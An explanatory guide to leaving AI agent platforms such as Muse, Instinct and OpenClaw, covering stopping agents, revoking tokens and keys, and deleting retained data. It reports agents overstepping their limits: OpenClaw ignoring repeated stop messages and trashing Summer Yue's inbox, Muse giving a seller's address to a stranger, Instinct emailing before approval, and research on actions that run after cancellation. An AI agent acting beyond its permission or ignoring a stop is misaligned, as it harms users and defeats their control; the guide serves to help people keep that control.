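# Leaving an AI agent platform after giving it access to your accounts

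## What people hand to an AI agent and what leaving has to undo

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in a person's own accounts, such as reading email, filling in forms, booking flights or buying things. An agent platform is the product that runs the agent, either on a company's servers or on the person's own machine. Before the agent can do much, the person has to give it permission to use their accounts on their behalf, which is called delegated access. Granting this access takes a few taps, but undoing it takes longer because the permission and the information the agent gathered with it are each stored in several places.

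Grantham-Philips (2026), in the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, explains that a standard chatbot responds when someone types, while an agent runs the same kind of model in a loop and can take further steps between prompts. For example, people ask a chatbot to draft an email, but they ask an agent to find the relevant information, write the email and send it (Bhatia, 2026, *I've been using an AI agent for a month*). Someone who loses interest in a chatbot can simply stop typing, but an agent may keep working in their inbox after they stop using it.

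Leaving an AI agent platform matters more than leaving most software, because a person who cannot withdraw an agent's authority does not control the agent, however many settings and approval prompts it has. Anyone can test whether they have that control by trying to leave. The evidence is mostly routine, such as access tokens, billing pages and deletion forms.

### Instinct, Muse and OpenClaw

Three products cover most of the ways people were using personal agents in late 2026. Muse, which Meta released on 8 September, is the one for a mass audience. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer that exists as software in Meta's cloud. The data and credentials for each connected service stay on that machine. (A connected service is an outside account that the agent can reach, such as Gmail or a bank, and a credential is anything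 that proves the right to enter it.) Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and Meta designed it to check with the user before it sends an email or buys something.

Instinct is an invite-only assistant that people text, according to Azhar (2026) in *Your agent, whose interests?*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Spear Street Technology as its developer. Bhatia used it through WhatsApp, connected a Gmail account to get a digest every morning, and had it write to airlines to claim missing points. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that the terms give the company a perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, and that the assistant can capture screen recordings and keyboard input.

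OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own machines. *Agents Without Broad Personal Data*, a note from the investor research firm Sacra, says this appeals to users because the agent can act without one company holding their whole personal record. But many users connect OpenClaw to a language model that a company hosts, so some of what the agent reads still leaves the machine. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), adds that even a model running entirely at home can leak data to third parties through the tools it uses on the web.

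Only Muse has usable audience figures. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data, counted just over 3 million people who gave the agent at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million who used it in some way. The two sets of figures may cover different weeks, so the gap between them is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that millions of people set up an agent and then left it unused. Leaving an agent unused does not by itself end its access to connected accounts, though that access can expire if the user or the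 connected service set an end date.

### What the user hands over

Veronica Rivera, who teaches security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is "similar to handing someone your keys and a to-do list". People can give an agent several kinds of access, which do not all work the same way.

Some services have a formal way to authorize other software. The user approves the agent there, and the service keeps a grant, which is a record that this user has authorized this app. Other services issue an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use the account through a program. Many keys work until somebody deletes them. Where neither option exists, the agent can open a browser and log in as the user with a saved password. Muse stores passwords that people type into its browser and can use them without the model reading them. This protects the password,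 but the login looks ordinary to the service, so the agent won't appear in the service's list of authorized apps, the obvious place to look when leaving.

Mailbox access needs particular care because it can let an agent into accounts that the user never meant to connect. Many services send login codes and password-reset links by email, and an agent that can read the mail can read those too.

Users can also easily misjudge an agent's permissions on the device itself. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone responded that the integration is opt-in and requires turning on two separate settings, Apple's Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he turned on neither. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*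 (2026) later described internal Meta posts according to which Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages. That lends Aten's account some support, though the posts may concern other cases. On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls to the Mac because agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this.

Standing approvals are just as easy to forget. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted a stranger's offer, given out Robb's address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived outside his house late at night. Robb traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted at the start. He had assumed the agent would still check with him.

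| What the user hands over | Where it lives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and tokens | The grant at the connected service, the tokens with the platform | Removing the app in the connected service's settings |
| API keys | The issuing service, with a copy wherever the agent runs | Deleting the key at the issuing service |
| Saved passwords, login codes and sessions | The platform's credential store or the agent's browser | Changing the password and signing out every session at the service; codes expire by themselves |
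| Device permissions | The settings of the phone or computer | Switching them off there |
| Scheduled tasks and standing approvals | The platform's servers, or the user's machine with OpenClaw | Cancelling them in the agent's own controls |
| Payment details | The platform's billing system, an app store, or a payment wallet | Cancelling the plan where the user bought it, and disconnecting the wallet |
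| Agent memory (notes, summaries and preferences kept between sessions) | The platform's servers, or files on the user's disk with OpenClaw | Deletion by the platform, or by the user on their own disk |
| Copies of mail and files | The same places as agent memory, and sometimes the logs and backups | Deletion, on the platform's timetable if it holds them |

The middle column matters most because users can't act for themselves on the platform's servers, as they can at Google or on their own phone. They can only use the button the platform provides or send it a request. Even one connection leaves a good deal of data there. Abacus AI's *Data Deletion*, which covers the AI assistant company's own link to Meta accounts, lists encrypted access tokens, the connector's configuration, activity logs and any content the user chose to synchronize.

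The card that pays for the platform is separate from whatever the agent uses to pay for other things, though the two are easy to confuse. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a one-time card number for the purchase and keeps the real one hidden. This is a sound design because a number leaked by the merchant is useless. However, the wallet stays connected after the purchase, and the user has to disconnect it separately.

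Agents copy data quickly. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. An agent that reads an inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, as Rivera pointed out, and they may not have agreed to that.

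### Connecting a mailbox, step by step

Suppose someone connects a Gmail account to an agent. The agent's app opens a Google page where they sign in, so the platform never receives the password. Google lists the permissions the app is requesting, which might include reading and sending messages, and records the grant once the user agrees.

Next, Google passes the platform a short-lived code, which the platform's server exchanges for two tokens. The access token gives the platform access to the mailbox for about an hour, and the platform attaches it to every request to fetch messages or send a reply. The refresh token lasts far longer, often until somebody cancels it. The platform can't use it to fetch mail, only to get a new access token from Google when the old one expires. An agent can therefore prepare a digest every morning with a new access token, without the user having to renew the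 permission they gave in September.

Revoking an agent's access makes its credential or grant invalid at the service that accepts it. The user can do this in their Google account settings without any help from the platform. Waiting an hour or signing out of Gmail on a phone does not end the agent's access. Channable's *How to delete your Meta Facebook connection*, a help page for an advertising tool, describes the same mechanism at Facebook, where removing the app from the "Apps and Websites" list invalidates its access token at once. Some other services issue access tokens that work until they expire, so an agent may keep access for some minutes after the user revokes the grant.

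A disconnect button inside the agent's own app may prompt the platform to have Google revoke the grant, or it may only delete the platform's copy of the tokens. The two look the same to the user. Meta promises that people can disconnect a service from Muse whenever they want, but does not specify in its launch statement which of the two happens.

### Cancelling, uninstalling, revoking and closing

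Leaving an AI agent platform takes at least four separate steps, though people tend to think of it as one, roughly deleting the agent. Completing any one step can leave the others undone.

Cancelling a Muse subscription stops the next charge but may stop nothing else. Meta offers the agent free for most purposes and sells subscriptions to people who want more, so someone who cancels presumably still has a working agent with all its connections in place.

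Uninstalling only removes software from a device. Muse and its stored credentials are in Meta's cloud, so deleting the app from a phone does not by itself remove them. People who use Instinct through WhatsApp have even less to uninstall, and deleting the conversation removes only the conversation. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, so removing it properly stops it, but any API key the user pasted into it remains valid at the service that issued it, and anyone with a copy can still use it.

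Revoking a grant stops new data from coming in from that service but doesn't delete the data already collected. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct worked from stored copies of the user Claire Vo's email after Vo had disconnected Google. Bhatia notes that people have to request deletion separately through Instinct's dashboard. Quickchat AI, which connects agents to Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, acknowledges in its notice *Meta Platform Data Deletion* that revoking access to its own product also stops only new data, and that conversations already in its inbox stay there.

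Closing the account undoes the most, but what it does varies more between companies than any other step. Abacus AI says that once it has verified a request, it will remove the connector, delete the credentials and delete personal data it no longer needs to provide the service. That would cover most of what leaving requires, though the user has to trust the company to do it. LikeClaw's *Privacy And Trust* warns that deleting an account does not change what an outside service received while the two were connected, and advises people to revoke connections at their source. LikeClaw is a small vendor, so its page is weak evidence about the large platforms, but the advice applies to them too, because access granted through Google belongs to the user's Google account and can remain after the agent account is closed. A subscription bought through a phone's app store can also continue, because the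 store handles the billing.

Two early users who described their experiences in October 2026 had real grievances with their agents but did not leave completely. After the episode with the keyboard, Robb "largely disconnected" Muse from his apps, in Grantham-Philips's words. He said he would consider re-enabling it one day, and then tested a rival, Grok Bot. Instinct sent an email before Bhatia had approved the final text, but Bhatia kept using it and told it to ask permission in future. Both users review technology for a living, so their experience shows little about how often ordinary users leave.

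### A complete exit and the order of its steps

An exit is complete when the agent has no running tasks and no valid credentials, the user faces no further charges, and the platform holds no retained copies beyond what the law requires. A retained copy is data from a connected service that the platform still holds after its access ends. Someone who has met only three of these conditions may feel that they have left, but the fourth can still cost them money or expose their mail.

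The definition leaves out what nobody can reverse, such as emails the agent has already sent. EFF notes that it typically isn't possible to remove the influence of someone's data from a model once a company has trained on it. The training opt-out, where a platform has one, is therefore worth using on the first day. Meta offers one for Muse. Instinct's perpetual licence, as worded, would outlast the user's departure.

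The first step in leaving is to stop the agent and its scheduled tasks, because an agent that is negotiating a sale can agree to a price while the user is still trying to cancel. This is also the time to write down every connection the agent has. Muse shows a complete trail of what it has done and plans to do, and OpenClaw keeps its settings in files on the user's disk. Either record may be the only full list of what the user handed over, and it can disappear when the account is closed or the software is removed.

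The user needs to revoke the agent's access before removing the software. At each connected service, the user removes the agent from the list of authorized apps, revokes its keys with the issuer, and changes passwords and ends sessions in the account's security settings. This way the user doesn't have to rely on the platform to act against its own interest. The platform can also no longer add to its store of mail and files through those connections.

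The next step is to cancel any paid plan while the user can still sign in to the billing page. A cancelled plan commonly runs to the end of the period already paid for, which leaves time to export. The user mainly needs to export the agent's memory and anything it produced that exists nowhere else. Revoking access early loses no mail, because the originals are still in the mailbox. The user should check that the export has arrived and opens before asking for deletion and closing the account, since a platform that deletes promptly could otherwise delete the only copy. Then they can remove the software and switch off its device permissions.

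Checking comes last because a deletion may take weeks and a stray charge shows up only on the next statement.

If the agent is sending messages or spending money without the user's approval and does not stop at once when told to, the user should set aside the usual order of steps and immediately revoke its access in the connected service. This may leave a booking or conversation unfinished, but the user can sort that out by hand.

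## Stopping an agent that is still working

The first step in leaving an agent platform is to stop the agent, which means stopping more than its current action. An agent halfway through a job usually has one action in progress, such as a request to a shop's website, and others queued behind it. It may have scheduled tasks, which the software will start tomorrow or every Monday even if the user doesn't open the app. It may also have started sub-agents, which are other agents that each do part of the job, sometimes on another company's servers.

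Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because closing the app can seem to cancel them. In February 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that if a scheduled task comes due while the computer is asleep or the app is closed, Anthropic's Cowork agent skips it, then runs it automatically once the computer wakes or the app reopens. According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks also resume after a restart. This helps after a crash, but it can surprise someone who switched the computer off to stop the agent.

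### Summer Yue's inbox

Sometimes a stop command does not reach the agent. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. In February 2026 she told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her main inbox and to do nothing until she said so, but it started clearing out the inbox anyway.

At 6:00 pm, according to a description of her screenshots on Willison's weblog, Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she could not stop it until she "killed all the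 processes on the host".

Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. She had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but she said the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, because an instruction typed into a chat is only text that the model reads, and the software can drop it without notice. A limit set outside the chat doesn't have this weakness. Yue only wanted suggestions, so permission to read the mailbox but not change it would have been enough.

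Compaction does not explain why the later messages failed, since they were new. According to release notes from the day after Yue's post (OpenClaw, 2026), test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run, along with stop words in several other languages. This suggests that the earlier version had passed those two messages to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw still recognizes a stop phrase only when it makes up the whole message, presumably so that a request like "stop by the post office" doesn't halt the agent. "Stop don't do anything" may therefore still fail. It helps to find out an agent's exact stop command before needing it.

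All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which the screenshots don't show.

### Products with no documented stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the workflow builder n8n. The index does not place the remaining six in either group. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which makes people reluctant to stop a single misbehaving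 agent. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and the end of the task.

For these findings, the researchers read public material and tried some demos but did not test the agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A product could therefore have an undocumented stop button, though a user would struggle to find it quickly. The current edition describes the market on 31 December 2025, before Meta released Muse, and its list of 30 agents does not include Muse, Instinct or OpenClaw.

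### How an action can finish after the stop

Even if a stop command exists and reaches the software, an action may still go through, and the user may see a message saying that the agent has stopped.

An agent can charge a user's card after the user has pressed stop. Suppose the agent is buying a train ticket. The language model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function, in this case one that makes a payment. The agent software starts the function on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, and waits for the result. When the user presses stop, the software marks the run as cancelled, stops waiting and reports that the agent has stopped. But this doesn't interrupt the function, which goes on to send the payment request. The payment company doesn't know about the cancellation, so it charges the card and returns a receipt, even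 though the software is no longer waiting for one.

In the example, the request had not yet left the computer when the user pressed stop, so better software could have prevented the charge. If the request had already left, no software on the user's side could have called it back.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured how often stop controls fail in agent frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build agents. Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that each contained one stop control and one action. The programs used no language model, so a failure could only come from the framework. Each action wrote a line to a log, and Khan defined failure in advance. A cancellation test failed if the line appeared after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

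| Framework | Action runs while another awaits approval | Action runs after cancellation | Action runs after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the timeout error arrives late |
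| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every framework let at least one kind of action through after cancellation. Whether an action got through depended on how the developer had written the tool. In three of the Python frameworks (LangGraph, Microsoft's and OpenAI's), a tool that the program could interrupt stopped cleanly, but the same tool running on a separate thread did not. Users can't see which kind they have. The OpenAI SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which avoids misleading developers, since the limit would not hold.

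The approval column matters for anyone who relies on rejecting an action to stop it. When an agent issues several actions at once and one needs approval, the pause holds only that one, and the others go ahead while the user reads the prompt. Khan then ran this test with real models, on three tasks that tended to produce such batches. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The framework carried out the risky batch whenever a model issued it.

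The 18% average is a poor guide to everyday use, because Khan chose the tasks to provoke the problem. On customer-service tasks from an outside benchmark, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time, although GPT-4o bundled two or more changes in 9 of 52 cases. All four models are also older than the ones people use now. Cancellation failures also occur outside the laboratory. Khan found a public bug report of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it, and another of a LangGraph component that ignored cancellation.

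Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that the agent's tools must get clearance from immediately before every outward action, such as sending an email or a payment. Once the user cancels a run, SoundGate blocks every later request from that run. A leftover thread can go on computing but can't send anything. SoundGate also holds actions that need approval, keeps rejected ones blocked and blocks duplicates. With it in place, none of the 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. In a check for side effects, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a typical delay of about a millisecond each.

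SoundGate covers only the tools that a developer has connected to it, although Khan also shows how to make the operating system block network traffic that bypasses it. It cannot recall a payment it has already released. People leaving a platform also can't install it on the platform's servers. Khan tested only open-source frameworks, because outsiders can't instrument closed services, so it is unknown how Muse or Instinct would do on these tests.

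### Ending all the work under one permission

A gate of this kind controls what leaves one system, but not what happens to a job that an agent has already handed to another company. In their September paper, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask when someone could truthfully say that all work under one permission has ended.

Zhu and Wang write that an agent's work can continue after a cancellation is acknowledged, a program exits and a token is revoked, though people take these signs as proof that it has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation means that a service received the request or tried to act on it. A program's exit means that one program on one machine has ended. A service that has revoked a token may already have accepted a job that will never present the token again. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent reserves something with a provider and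 places a message in a queue. The user then cancels, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a worker elsewhere picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action.

Their condition has two moments in it. The first is the cut, when the user's permission is retired centrally and nobody can issue new authority under it. The second is the fence, when an individual service starts refusing actions under the old permission. Each service puts up its own fence, and it can only do so after learning of the cut. For a cut *c*, a service *p* with fence *b* and any action *k* that *p* accepted under the old permission and had not closed out before the cut, the condition requires that

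*c* comes before *b*, and *k* comes before *b*,

and that *p* has issued a receipt for *k*. No service may accept anything under the old permission after its fence. Every message that one service had passed to another must also have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Any work that remains must have ended, or must continue under a different permission that is valid in its own right. The last clause protects shared work. If a sub-agent serves two people and one of them leaves, it can carry on for the other, but only after an explicit switch to the other person's permission.

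The protocol follows the same order. A central ledger records the cut and freezes a list of every service and channel involved. Each service puts up its fence, goes through its outstanding work and returns a signed statement. A coordinator compares the statements and matches messages sent against messages received, because two services can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. The verdict is "quiescent" (all work under the permission has ended), "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A lack of response never counts as success, however long it lasts.

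Zhu and Wang tested this on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process had an action ready, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both runs. It also went through when the ledger had recorded the cut but the receiving service had no fence. When the service also had a fence, it refused the identical action in both runs, and again after a restart and when the request came from a process that had started before the cut. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

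These tests show that the logic works on a single local system where the "actions" were harmless log entries, with no real email or payment provider involved. One of the paper's theorems describes a harder obstacle. If a service offers neither a full list of outstanding work nor a fence, nobody outside it can reliably confirm that the work has ended, and the right verdict is "indeterminate". A person leaving an agent platform today will usually be in that position with at least one service.

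### A weekend trip with three sub-agents

Suppose someone runs an agent on their laptop and asks it to organize a weekend away. The agent starts three sub-agents. The first runs on the laptop and is comparing hotels. The second runs on another company's server and is emailing six friends through the user's Gmail account, with two messages sent so far. The third runs on the laptop and has just sent a $180 payment request to a rail company. The company has received it, but its reply hasn't reached the laptop. The agent has also scheduled a price check for the next morning. Then the user changes their mind about the whole trip.

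| What the user does | Hotel search | Emails to friends | $180 payment | Tomorrow's price check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types "stop" in the chat | Stops if the software recognizes the command and passes it on | May continue | Goes through | Still runs |
| Presses cancel | Usually stops after the current step | More may go out before the other server acts | Goes through | Still runs |
| Kills the agent's processes on the laptop | Stops at once | Continue | Goes through | Cannot run until the software restarts |
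| Removes the agent's access to Gmail | Continues | Stop once Google rejects the token | Goes through | Still runs |
| Retires the permission, with fences at Gmail and the rail company | Can continue, but cannot lead to a booking under it | Stop at Gmail's fence | Goes through only if accepted before the fence | May run, but cannot lead to a purchase under it |

The first four rows show what the mechanisms described above allow, though details will vary by product. The last row is hypothetical because it assumes Gmail and the rail company both support Zhu and Wang's protocol.

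No single action available today stops everything, but two together nearly do. Killing the processes on the laptop ends the hotel search and prevents any further payment from there. Removing access at Google then stops the emails, because the sub-agent on the other server needs Gmail to send them. The user should delete the scheduled price check from the agent's files before restarting the software, in case the software resumes where it left off. The user has to take up the payment already made with the rail company.

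Users can't kill the processes of an agent that runs in the cloud, such as Muse, so they have to press cancel and then remove its access at each connected service.

### What can still be undone

Khan defines the commit point as the moment after which a tool can no longer undo an action by itself. An email reaches this point when the mail service accepts it for delivery, and a payment reaches it when the payment company takes the money. Stopping an agent before the commit point prevents the action. After that, the remedy depends on who can reverse the result.

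Users can undo some of the agent's actions themselves, though often only for a limited time. Yue's agent was issuing commands to trash emails, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days before deleting them permanently. Users can also restore archived mail, delete drafts, remove calendar entries and withdraw a listing. They should deal with anything that expires first.

Undoing a payment or booking depends on the merchant. If the merchant has only placed a hold on the card, it can release the hold. Once it has taken the money, the user needs a refund, and a non-refundable ticket may not qualify for one. Contacting the merchant at once helps, because the order may not have been processed yet.

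Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. When Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger, the stranger still knew it after the permission was changed. If a sub-agent has passed information to another company, that company may delete its copy but has already used the contents.

An agent stopped in the middle of a payment never receives the receipt, so its record may show that the payment failed or never happened, even if it went through. Someone who resumes the task or pays by hand could then pay twice. LangGraph and LangGraph.js add to this risk because they rerun a paused step from its beginning, and in Khan's tests an action that had happened before the pause happened again. The user should check the card account and ask the merchant before trying the payment again.

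## Withdrawing tokens, keys and passwords

Stopping an agent does not remove its access. Until the connected services refuse its credentials, the platform can restart it, and anyone who has copied the credentials can use them without the agent. Most people who leave have several kinds of credential to withdraw. Tokens are the easiest because a public standard describes how to cancel them.

### Who can revoke a token

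Google and many other services use OAuth 2.0 to let people authorize outside apps. It is the standard behind the permission page that opens when someone connects a mailbox. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, added a way to cancel tokens. The connected service provides a web address where an app can send a token it no longer needs. The service checks the app's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that app, and invalidates the token.

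RFC 7009 lets the platform cancel its own tokens by sending the connected service a request when someone logs out, switches identity or uninstalls the app. The user plays no part in this request. It is partly meant to prevent valid grants that the user doesn't know about, but RFC 7009 doesn't require the platform to send it. RFC 7009 also allows for users to remove the app in the connected service's settings, but it leaves the design of that option to each service.

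A service that follows RFC 7009 must be able to revoke refresh tokens. It should also be able to revoke access tokens, but the standard allows exceptions. When it revokes a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same grant, if it can. It may also cancel the refresh token when it revokes an access token, but it doesn't have to. A platform that revokes only an access token may therefore still hold a working refresh token, which it can use to get a new access token right away.

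The service returns the same success code whether it has cancelled a working token or received one that was already invalid. That is reasonable, since the token is useless either way, but a platform that sent the wrong string by mistake would also get the success code while the real token kept working. If the service replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the platform must assume the token still exists and may try again later. A disconnect button that shows "disconnected" without waiting for the reply could therefore be wrong.

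### A 60-minute token revoked at minute 5

An access token can keep working after you revoke it, depending on how the service checks it. Some tokens are only reference numbers, and the service looks up the matching record each time the agent presents one. Once the service marks the record as cancelled, the next request fails. Other tokens contain the permission and expiry time, so a mail server, for example, can approve a request without consulting the server that issued the token. This is faster, but the mail server can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless another system notifies it of the cancellation.

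Suppose a platform gets a 60-minute access token for a mailbox at 9:00, and the user removes the app in the mail service's settings at 9:05.

| Time | Service that looks up every token | Service that accepts self-contained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Issues the access token | Issues the access token |
| 9:05 | Cancels the grant, the refresh token and the access token | Cancels the grant and the refresh token |
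| 9:06 | Refuses the agent's request for new mail | Accepts the request |
| 9:59 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 10:00 | Refuses to issue a new token | The old token expires, and the service refuses to issue a new one |

In the right-hand column, the agent keeps its access for 55 minutes after the user withdraws it. An agent fetching 100 messages a minute could copy 5,500 in that time. Even in the left-hand column, there can be a short delay before the withdrawal takes effect on all of the service's machines. Lodderstedt and colleagues ask services to keep this delay as short as possible.

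If a disconnect button deletes only the platform's copies of the tokens, the access you granted remains in place at the connected service. The platform can no longer use it, but a thief who had already copied the refresh token and the platform's app credentials could keep getting new access tokens, possibly for months. This is a good reason to remove the app at the connected service even after the platform confirms the disconnection.

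### Keys, passwords and browser sessions

RFC 7009 covers only tokens. For everything else, the user has to use each service's own controls. Deleting an API key doesn't end a browser session, and changing a password doesn't reliably cancel a grant. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, points out that OAuth tokens work without the user's password and remain valid after it changes. Some services may still cancel certain grants after a password change.

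If the agent could read the user's email, it is safer to cut off its access to the mailbox first, then change the other passwords and sign out every session at each service. Otherwise, when the user changes a shop password, for example, the agent may be able to reset it through a link sent to the mailbox.

Several programs may share one API key, so deleting it cuts off the agent but also breaks any backup script or website that uses it. The user can create a new key, move the other programs to it and then delete the old one. If the user skips the last step because everything already works, the agent's key remains valid.

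A person can sign in to an agent platform with a Google account and also give the platform access to that account. Ending the sign-in does not end the access, or the reverse. In a forum post titled *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor described signing in with Google, revoking every session in the Google account's settings, and finding that Cursor still worked. Google probably confirmed the user's identity once, and Cursor then opened its own session. This is a single report, but many sites handle outside logins this way.

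Signing back in can also restore some of the removed access. Someone who has removed the platform from their Google account and then returns to cancel a subscription may see the permission page again. They should approve only what the sign-in needs, and check Google's list of connected apps again afterwards.

Some services don't provide the controls that this method needs. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools and Codex CLI*, describes a developer who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a desktop, a laptop, an office workstation and several rented servers. According to the post, the developer couldn't list those authorizations, see which were in use, or revoke them individually. OpenAI may have changed this since, but the complaint shows how easily someone can lose track of authorizations. Leaving a platform involves dealing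 with logins saved on old servers as well as those on devices still in use.

### What removing OpenClaw leaves behind

OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and stores credentials there. OX Security's *You Can’t Just “Delete” OpenClaw* reports tests from early 2026 in which researchers removed secret keys through OpenClaw's web interface, then found the keys still on the disk.

They also followed an instruction many people find online to remove the program with npm, the tool that installs it. This deleted the program, including OpenClaw's official cleanup command, `openclaw uninstall`, but left the program's folder on the disk with the keys and settings inside. A user who realized the mistake afterwards had to find and delete the folder by hand.

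OX sells security products and had been warning about OpenClaw for a week when it published these results, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious. Its tests are simple, though, and anyone with a spare computer could repeat them. One conclusion is too strong, because people could still run the cleanup command if they knew how. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* (2026), a guide from January of that year, when the product was still called Clawdbot, already explained how to run the uninstaller through npx, which fetches a program and runs it without permanently installing it. The guide also covers a case missing from OX's write-up, in which the program is gone but its background service is still running. The user has to remove that service separately because it keeps the agent available.

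OpenClaw's later instructions still list removing the npm package and deleting the stored data as separate steps. According to them, each profile a user has set up has its own folder. It is unclear whether newer versions have fixed the fault in the web interface, so users should check the files.

OX's own cleanup commands need the same caution. They delete `~/.clawdbot` and `~/clawdbot`, but OX reports that the folder left behind in its npm test was `~/.openclaw`. Someone who copied the commands exactly could delete the old Clawdbot folders and leave the one containing the keys.

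Leftover keys are dangerous because other software can read them. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* explains that OpenClaw kept every key in one unencrypted file, which all of its skills (add-on packages that users install) could read. By February 2026, researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the public registry, and most of them targeted that file. Deleted keys also survived in backup copies. Auth0, which sells a replacement for this arrangement, slightly overstates the risk when it says that keys users had replaced were still available to thieves. The backups would still contain the old key, but it would be useless if the user had also cancelled it at the service that issued it.

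Cancelling keys with their issuer matters more than deleting the agent's folder, because an active key still works from a backup, a synchronized folder or a stolen copy. Once every key is cancelled, a leftover folder is clutter and perhaps some private notes. OX recommends both cancelling the keys and deleting the folder, and also covers chat apps. OpenClaw can appear in WhatsApp as a linked device and in Telegram as an active session, and the user has to log it out of each.

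### Logging out and uninstalling

Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote RFC 7009 with logging out and uninstalling in mind, but what those actions do still depends on the product. According to Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth Tokens*, logging out of a mobile app built with the company's tools both clears the credentials on the phone and revokes the refresh token on the server.

Uninstalling an agent from Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, may not delete its credentials. In December 2025, a developer posting as DOI asked on a Microsoft forum why an agent's credentials survived after the user had uninstalled it (*How can users delete/reset OAuth credentials in a Declarative Agent*, 2025). A Microsoft moderator replied that Teams gave users no built-in way to clear them, which would leave users dependent on the agent's developer to provide one. A central Microsoft service stores the tokens, and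 they can persist after an uninstall for several reasons, including an organization's settings. The moderator recommended that developers add a "log out" action that tells the server to discard the tokens, and mentioned removing the user's consent by hand as part of a fuller reset. A forum reply is less reliable than formal documentation, and Microsoft may have changed the product in the year since.

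Logging out of a coding agent may not revoke its tokens. SynapseAI's *OAuth tokens should be revoked server-side on claude logout*, an automatically generated page about software errors, points to a public request that Anthropic's Claude Code revoke its tokens on the server when a user logs out or when a temporary development environment shuts down. The request suggests that logging out had removed only the local copy, but it doesn't establish how Claude Code behaved, and it is unclear whether Anthropic made the change.

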